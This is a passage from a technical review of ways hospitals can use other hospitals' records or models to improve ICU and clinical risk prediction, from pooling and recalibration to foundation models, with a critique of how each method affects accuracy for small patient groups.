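With one existing data set and one candidate, ρ² is the squared correlation between two lists that each have one entry per feature. The first list is the target population's true average minus the training sample's average. The second is the candidate's average minus the training sample's average. If the training sample happens to be younger and less ill than the target population, a candidate with older and sicker patients corrects the error and has a high ρ². When there is no distribution shift, ρ² is the candidate's share of the combined records, so adding 1,500 records to an existing 1,500 halves the excess error.

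Zhang and Rothenhäusler tested the coefficient on census data, predicting income in California from 30 Californians and 1,000 people from one other state. The coefficient was higher for New York and New Jersey than for Pennsylvania and Ohio, and data from states with higher coefficients generally led to lower errors. But the forecast assumes the model weights the two sources optimally, so it doesn't directly apply to plain pooling.

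The method also depends on two assumptions that hospitals may not meet. One is that the target population's true averages come from outside the training sample. If a hospital trains on every record it has, its first list will be all zeros. The other is that populations differ through many small random changes, so that the size of the shift in the features indicates how far the relation between features and outcome has shifted. A hospital that never sends its drug infusion records to the database differs in one large, systematic way. According to the paper, the method can also be unstable with small samples.

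The same theory gives a rule for spending a budget. Let c be the price of an outside record divided by the price of a local one, n the number of outside records already bought, and v the strength of the shift. The next outside record is better value than a local one as long as

c × (v × n + 1)² < 1.

If outside records cost a quarter as much as local ones and v is 0.001, the hospital should buy outside records until it has 1,000 and then buy local ones. Those 1,000 outside records are worth 1 / (0.001 + 1/1,000) = 500 local records and cost as much as 250.

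Scheltjens and colleagues (2023), in *Client Recruitment for Federated Learning in ICU Length of Stay Prediction*, chose among 189 eICU hospitals using even less information. In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. Before training, each hospital reported its number of patients, n, and the distribution of their lengths of stay over ten ranges. The researchers gave each hospital one penalty for differing from the overall distribution and another, proportional to 1/√n, for having few patients. They recruited the hospitals with the lowest total penalties. The resulting models trained faster and predicted length of stay better than models from the standard procedure.

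This is encouraging for selecting hospitals with little computation, but the aim was a good model for hospitals in general. The rule favours large, typical hospitals and would make the same choices for every target, so it may not pick the most useful sources for an unusual hospital such as 73.

### Choosing records to help one group

Tan and colleagues tested three simple rules for choosing a hospital whose records would help a particular patient group. The first is to add the hospital where the group makes up the largest share of patients, and the second is to add the one with the most patients from the group. The third is to add the hospital whose patients from the group are most similar to the target hospital's, based on a similarity score calculated only from that group's records.

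With logistic regression in eICU, none of the three had a statistically significant relationship with the change in the group's accuracy or AUC. Boosted trees gave similar results. With the LSTM, all three predicted gains for Black patients but not for the other groups. Tan and colleagues do not consider this reliable, because it did not recur across groups or models. The largest LSTM gains for Black patients also came from hospitals 199 and 338, which had about 40 Black patients each.

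The rules may still be useful despite these failures, because noise can hide a real relationship. Suppose the true gains for Black patients vary between pairs of hospitals with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 6 points. Even a perfect forecast would then correlate with the measured gains at only 2 / √(2² + 6²), or about 0.32. A forecast that correlates at 0.5 with the true gains would correlate at about 0.16 with the measured gains, just below the 0.17 needed for significance with 132 pairs. The results for White patients are stronger evidence against the rules, because accuracy for that group is much less noisy.

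The subgroup similarity score has another problem when groups are small. Hospitals 199 and 338 have 83 Black patients between them. A logistic classifier with 52 features and a constant can usually separate 83 records perfectly by chance, even if the two hospitals treat identical patients. If the score is computed on the same records used to fit the classifier, it would be close to 1 for almost any pair of hospitals with so few patients in the group.

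The checks on MIMIC-IV add little evidence. They have only nine combinations of admission types for each group, so a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in absolute value to be significant. The share of "Other" patients correlated at −0.62 with that group's gains, and the share of White patients correlated at 0.58 with theirs. Both correlations fall short of significance, though they are not close to zero.

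Tan and colleagues also noticed that the target hospital seemed to matter more than the source of the added records. Some targets, such as 443 and 252, gained from nearly any addition, while others, such as 199 and 73, gained little or lost. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in AUC for two of these hospitals, with logistic regression gaining an average of 0.023 at 252 and 0.004 at 199, but they found an average gain of 0.024 at 73. Accuracy has little room to improve at a hospital where 98.1% of patients survive.

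### Selecting by mean discrepancy

After rejecting the three rules, Tan and colleagues propose adding the source that most reduces the group's mean discrepancy, the gap between the share of the group that the model flags and the share that dies. They base this on the correlation between changes in discrepancy and changes in accuracy, but that correlation arises partly from how the two quantities are calculated.

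To apply the rule, a hospital has to train a new model with each candidate's records, run it on target-hospital patients from the group, and compare the number flagged with the number who died. It could use the same predictions and outcomes to measure accuracy directly and count the deaths the model missed. The rule can therefore test records the hospital already has, but it can't forecast which ones are worth acquiring.

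Discrepancy does need slightly less information than accuracy. The hospital has to know how many patients in the group died, but not which ones, so a published death rate for the group would be enough. However, discrepancy doesn't show whether the model flagged the right people.

When used as a validation test, the rule also has to use different patients from the final evaluation. Otherwise, the hospital will choose whichever source happened to suit its test patients and report that lucky result as the gain. At hospital 199, splitting the 42 Black patients equally among training, selection and final testing would leave 14 for each, and one changed prediction among 14 moves the discrepancy by 7 points.

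A version of the idea could work in advance. If the local model flags too few patients in a group, the hospital could look for a source where that group has a higher death rate, or a lower one if the model flags too many. It would need only the death rate for each group at each candidate hospital. Tan and colleagues didn't test this, and the comparisons by Shen and colleagues don't settle whether it would work, because they measured AUC, which can stay the same when a model starts to flag more patients.

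## What works better than simply pooling the records?

A hospital using outside records can correct the finished model's risk scores, adjust another hospital's model using its own patients' records, or change the training so that differences between hospitals do less harm.

### Correcting the risk scores afterwards

Recalibration corrects a model's predictions without changing the model. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which learns a curve that converts predicted risk to corrected risk. They fitted the curve on patients held out of training. It can have any shape as long as it never falls, so the correction never reverses the order of two patients' risks.

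Suppose 200 held-out patients, sorted by predicted risk, form four groups of 50.

| Average predicted risk | Deaths | Observed death rate | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 5% | 4 | 8% | 6% |
| 10% | 2 | 4% | 6% |
| 30% | 8 | 16% | 16% |

The observed death rate drops from the second group to the third, so the method merges them and assigns both their combined rate, 6 deaths in 100. The real procedure does the same, starting with individual patients.

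The AUC hardly changes because patients stay in the same order, apart from new ties. Accuracy changes only when patients cross the cut-off, so the procedure has the same effect on accuracy as moving the cut-off equally for everyone. If a model's risk estimates are too high for White patients and too low for Black patients, one curve can't correct both.

Tan and colleagues held back 200 records for each model, drawn from the same mixture as the training data. After a second hospital's data is added, about half of these records would come from that hospital, so the curve fits the average of the two hospitals rather than the target hospital. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over target hospitals.

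| Added hospital | Black | Black, recalibrated | Other | Other, recalibrated | White | White, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +3.4 | +6.1 | +8.7 | +2.3 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −5.9 | −3.4 | −13.0 | −3.4 | +1.2 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that adding data and recalibrating gives, on average, the highest best-case results and better worst-case results. The best-case finding holds for White and "Other" patients but not for Black patients, and the worst-case finding holds only for White patients. With the worst added hospital, recalibration increased the losses for Black and "Other" patients, and the unweighted average of the three groups' worst cases fell from −3.6 to −5.9.

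White patients gained in all three rows, as we would expect if one curve mostly fits the largest group. But the evidence for this is weak. If the paper's margins are standard errors, the 9.6-point drop for "Other" patients is about 1.8 standard errors, the 4.6-point gain for White patients is about 1.7, and the 1.8-point drop for Black patients could easily be chance.

The paper also compares adding the best hospital without recalibration to adding the worst hospital with recalibration. Adding the best hospital does better for most groups, and Tan and colleagues infer that choosing data matters more than recalibrating. But they picked the best and worst hospitals after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in favour of choosing data.

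A separate curve for each group would avoid the problem of a shared cut-off, but 200 patients from hospital 199 would include only about three Black patients, and probably none who died.

### Refitting an outside model

Londschien and colleagues start from a model trained elsewhere and let local patients adjust it. For boosted trees, they keep every question that the trees ask and change only the leaf values, the amounts that each final group of patients adds to the prediction. They go through the trees in order, send the local patients down each one, and work out which leaf values would fit them best given the trees already adjusted. The result is a compromise:

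leaf value = d × old value + (1 − d) × new value.

Suppose a leaf adds 0.30 in the external model and the local data give 0.10. If d, the weight on the external value, is 0.6, the refitted leaf adds 0.22. Cross-validation on the local patients sets d. A leaf that no local patient reaches keeps its old value, whereas LightGBM's built-in refitting shrinks it towards zero.

This needs fewer patients than training a new model because each tree has at most eight leaves, and estimating eight averages is much easier than finding the right questions and thresholds.

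For linear models, they choose the weights that minimise

squared error on local patients + α × squared distance from the external weights.

Suppose a model has one feature, scaled to a variance of 1. The external weight is 0.5, and fitting the model to the local patients alone gives 0.3. If α equals the number of local patients, the refitted weight is 0.4. With nine times as many local patients and the same α, it is 0.32. The same method works for logistic regression, with a suitable measure of error in place of the squared error.

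The hospital needs only the other hospitals' model, not their records. Refitting works best in the middle of the three ranges of local data.

The results are for whole databases, not for patient groups. Refitting could have the same weakness as recalibration, because nearly all the new leaf values at a hospital such as 199 would reflect White patients.

### Penalising errors that a whole hospital shares

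A hospital with no usable records of its own can't refit anything. For that case, Londschien and colleagues tested anchor regression, which changes how the external model learns from several databases. It minimises

total squared error + (γ − 1) × the sum over databases of n × (average error)²,

where n is the number of records in a database and γ is at least 1. At γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. Errors within a database that cancel out add nothing to the penalty. An error that all its patients share counts γ times as much as it otherwise would.

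Some hospitals are quicker than others to give drugs that raise blood pressure, so a prescription for one is an unreliable sign of severe illness, like donepezil in the dementia example. The penalty steers training away from features that cause such errors.

For linear models, under the theory's assumptions, this training is guaranteed to give the smallest worst-case error over new hospitals that differ in the same directions as the training hospitals, but more strongly. A larger γ covers larger differences. Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, calling it anchor boosting, but the guarantee does not carry over.

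Anchor boosting lowered the squared error of creatinine predictions made 24 hours ahead by about 1% in eICU, the Swiss database, the older Boston data and a group of Chicago hospitals, and by about 3% at the Chinese children's hospital. Linear anchor regression lowered the error by 1% to 3% in Salzburg, at the children's hospital and at the Chinese hospital whose patients all had infections.

A 1% gain can be worth a lot of data. For several databases, a local model needed about twice as many patients to match the anchor model as to match the ordinary external one. At the children's hospital, though, a local model needed fewer than 100 patients to match either, so the 3% gain there has little practical value.

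These are the gains at favourable values of γ, but a hospital without data can't use its own patients to choose γ. Londschien and colleagues left out one training database at a time and chose the γ that best predicted the omitted database. This usually gave a γ between 1 and 4, which works for ordinary adult units but is too small for the most unusual targets, where the method can help most. The best γ also depends on the usual penalty on large weights. Making that penalty ten times stronger lowered the best γ for the linear model by about a factor of ten.

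Rockenschaub and colleagues found no consistent benefit from five other training methods with the same aim, so even small gains are notable, though these gains did not appear for every database.

Londschien and colleagues also tried other labels in place of the database, such as admission type, insurance, diagnosis codes or the individual patient, and the penalty could still help, but they did not try race. A penalty on each racial group's average error would be similar to Tan and colleagues' idea of reducing mean discrepancy during training. Because the penalty grows with n, it would do little for a group of 40 patients unless developers gave small groups extra weight.

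### Six ways to train a neural network

Tranchellini and colleagues compared five strategies for deploying neural networks that predict sepsis six hours ahead, one of which they split into fine-tuning and retraining.

| Strategy | How it works | Needed from the other hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer | Use the outside network unchanged | Model |
| Fine-tuning | Update only the last layers on local patients and freeze the rest | Model |
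| Retraining | Start from the outside network and update every weight, in small steps, on local patients | Model |
| Local training | Start from random weights and use local patients only | Nothing |
| Supervised domain adaptation | Train on both hospitals' labelled records and penalise differences between them inside the network | Records |
| Pooling | Train on both hospitals' records together | Records |

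Domain adaptation minimises

error at the other hospital + error at the target + λ × distance,

where the distance compares the two hospitals' patients after the network has turned their measurements into internal features. One version, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy, unrelated to Tan and colleagues' measure), compares averages of those features after a transformation that also captures their spread. The other, CORAL, compares how the features vary together. If the internal features look alike at both hospitals, a rule learned at one is more likely to work at the other. The risk is that the network also removes real differences, for example when one hospital's patients are sicker.

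The team tested four transfers between the Swiss database and the two American ones, using three types of network and between 5% and 100% of each target database's training data.

| Local stays | Best strategy, averaged over the networks |
|---|---|
| Up to 8,000 | Retraining, then pooling |
| 8,000 to 32,000 | Domain adaptation |
| More than 32,000 | Pooling by AUC, local training by a precision-based score |

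With a tenth of the target data or less, retraining and pooling beat fine-tuning and direct transfer by up to 14% in AUC. With intermediate amounts of target data, domain adaptation beat retraining and fine-tuning by 3% to 8% and varied least between runs. Fine-tuning lagged throughout, although it is the usual method in the literature, perhaps because the frozen layers retain too many patterns specific to the first hospital.

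Domain adaptation may have succeeded because the team repeated the smaller data set until it matched the larger one, rather than because of the penalty. When they combined 4,800 Swiss stays with 100,000 from eICU, each Swiss stay appeared about 21 times in every pass through the data, so Swiss patients had half the influence on training, compared with about 5% in a plain mixture. De Silva and colleagues found that giving target samples more weight is enough to prevent the rise in error, and a weighted version of pooling might have closed much of the gap here.

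The size ranges also contain different databases. The Swiss database has only about 24,000 training stays, so it never appears as a large target. The last row of the table therefore covers only cases where a modest amount of Swiss data was added to a large American database.

Each of the 12 eICU hospitals in the central studies falls near the bottom of the smallest size range. The result favours retraining for them, which needs no outside records. The comparison extends down to the smallest Swiss sample, which had about 1,200 stays and roughly 76 cases of sepsis. Tranchellini and colleagues report scores for all patients together, not by race or sex.

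### Weighting each hospital's model

Instead of deciding which hospitals to add, a developer can train a model at every hospital and let local patients decide how much each one counts. Bayly, Tripodis and colleagues (2026), in *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data*, do this for predictions of when an event will happen. They train three types of model at each site and on the pooled data, then combine them:

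prediction = α₁ × model 1 + α₂ × model 2 + …

The method gives each site a weight, which can't be negative, and the weights must add up to one. It chooses the weights that best predict outcomes in a small sample of target patients. A site therefore gets a large weight if age or test scores affect risk there much as they do at the target, and little or no weight if they don't.

In simulations, four source sites had 1,500 patients each, and two of the sites were similar to the target. When the sites' true effects differed moderately, a local model trained on 25 target patients had an error of 0.028, compared with 0.016 for the combined model. With 150 target patients, the errors were 0.008 and 0.006. Adding the same target patients to the pooled data hardly improved the pooled model, because they were a tiny part of the data. With no target patients, the weighted method was no better than pooling,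 and it was clearly worse when the sites differed most.

Bayly and colleagues then used five features to predict progression from mild cognitive impairment to dementia in 1,850 patients at ten US Alzheimer's centres. Each centre in turn was the target and supplied up to 100 patients for choosing the weights. The weighted method did better than the pooled learner at six centres, about the same at three and worse at one. At centre E, the weighted method's prediction error (the integrated Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome over time) fell from 0.147 with no local patients to 0.124 with the full local sample, while the pooled learner's error stayed at about 0.141.

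Bayly and colleagues suggest that the method works best where another centre closely resembles the target, but their own examples fit this poorly. Centre G had a very close match and gained almost nothing, while the six centres that improved included centre B, which had no close match. Small test sets may explain this. Centre E had 124 patients, so each test set held about 37, of whom about nine developed dementia.

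The local sample can be small, but its outcomes must be known, which takes years of follow-up for dementia and only days for death in intensive care. The method must also set 33 weights using at most 100 patients, which made it less stable than pooling in simulations where the sites did not differ. The comparison covers centres but not groups of patients within them.

### Starting from a shared foundation model

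The last approach does most of the learning in a stage that needs no outcome labels. An EHR foundation model is a large network trained on millions of patient histories, often by predicting the next entry in each record. A hospital uses the network to turn each of its patients' histories into a list of numbers, then fits a logistic regression to predict the outcome it cares about from those numbers.

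Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023), in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, tested a foundation model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients. They tested it on data from a children's hospital in Toronto and on MIMIC-IV, both unchanged and after continued pretraining, in which the model is trained further to predict the next entries in the new hospital's records. The table shows the average AUC over eight outcomes.

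| Hospital | Local boosted trees | Stanford model, unchanged | Stanford model, continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.855 | 0.880 | 0.901 |
| Boston | 0.807 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

The gains were statistically significant only after continued pretraining. The model then needed 128 labelled patients to match boosted trees trained on all the labelled data. Where possible, half of those patients had the outcome.

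A hospital needs more data than that figure suggests. In Boston, 3.6% of patients died in hospital, so finding 64 deaths takes about 1,800 admissions. Guo and colleagues also tuned their models on the full set of labelled validation patients, more than 6,000 in Boston. To match a foundation model trained entirely on local records, continued pretraining used about 160,000 patients in Toronto and 116,000 in Boston. This is 60% to 90% less data than training from scratch, but far more than one intensive care unit has.

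*FoMoH* (Jeanselme, Jing and colleagues, 2025) reported a less favourable result when it tested a different Stanford model at Columbia University's hospital in New York without continued pretraining. The model did worse than both the same model trained on Columbia's records and ordinary models built for each task. Columbia's records were much denser than the ones it was trained on, with patients averaging 118 distinct recorded events a year, compared with 29 at Stanford. This result covers one model at one new hospital, and it doesn't show whether continued pretraining would have closed the gap.

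Nicora, Negri and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-continental generalizability of EHR foundation model*, used the Stanford model from the 2023 study, unchanged, to predict length of stay at a hospital in Pavia, Italy. Across all departments, the model explained 70.5% of the variation in the logarithm of length of stay. Much of that may come from distinguishing between departments, since the median stay was 2 days in surgery and 22 in rehabilitation. Within rehabilitation, the model explained 33% of the variation, compared with 36% for simple counts of the codes in each record. In oncology, the figures were 16% and 17%. Only 36% of the Italian drug codes had an equivalent that the model could use.

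Two other studies also suggest modest gains. *Bridging the EHR Divide* (2026) transferred a network pretrained on Taiwanese records to MIMIC-IV. Its AUC for predicting readmission within 30 days was 0.633, compared with 0.625 for a network trained from scratch and 0.637 for one pretrained on MIMIC-IV. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) adapted models to new hospitals. With all of a new hospital's training data, the adapted models came close to models trained only on that hospital's data, so the outside data added little when local data were plentiful.

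Large networks may not do much better than simpler methods in intensive care either. According to Londschien and colleagues, the large network in *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* performed about as well at a new hospital as a model trained on several thousand of that hospital's patients, and so did their boosted trees.

Guo and colleagues did not examine fairness, and the Toronto hospital does not routinely collect race. Jeanselme and colleagues measured fairness by race, gender and how often patients use health care. They ranked the six foundation models and the best ordinary model on each prediction task, with 1 as the fairest. The ordinary model's average rank was 6.1 at Columbia and 6.3 in MIMIC-IV, while every foundation model averaged between 3 and 4.

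Ranks don't show how large the gaps between groups were, and many patients had no recorded race or other identifier. The foundation models in this comparison were also trained on the same hospital's records, so the ranking doesn't show how a hospital's smaller groups would fare if it adopted a model from elsewhere.
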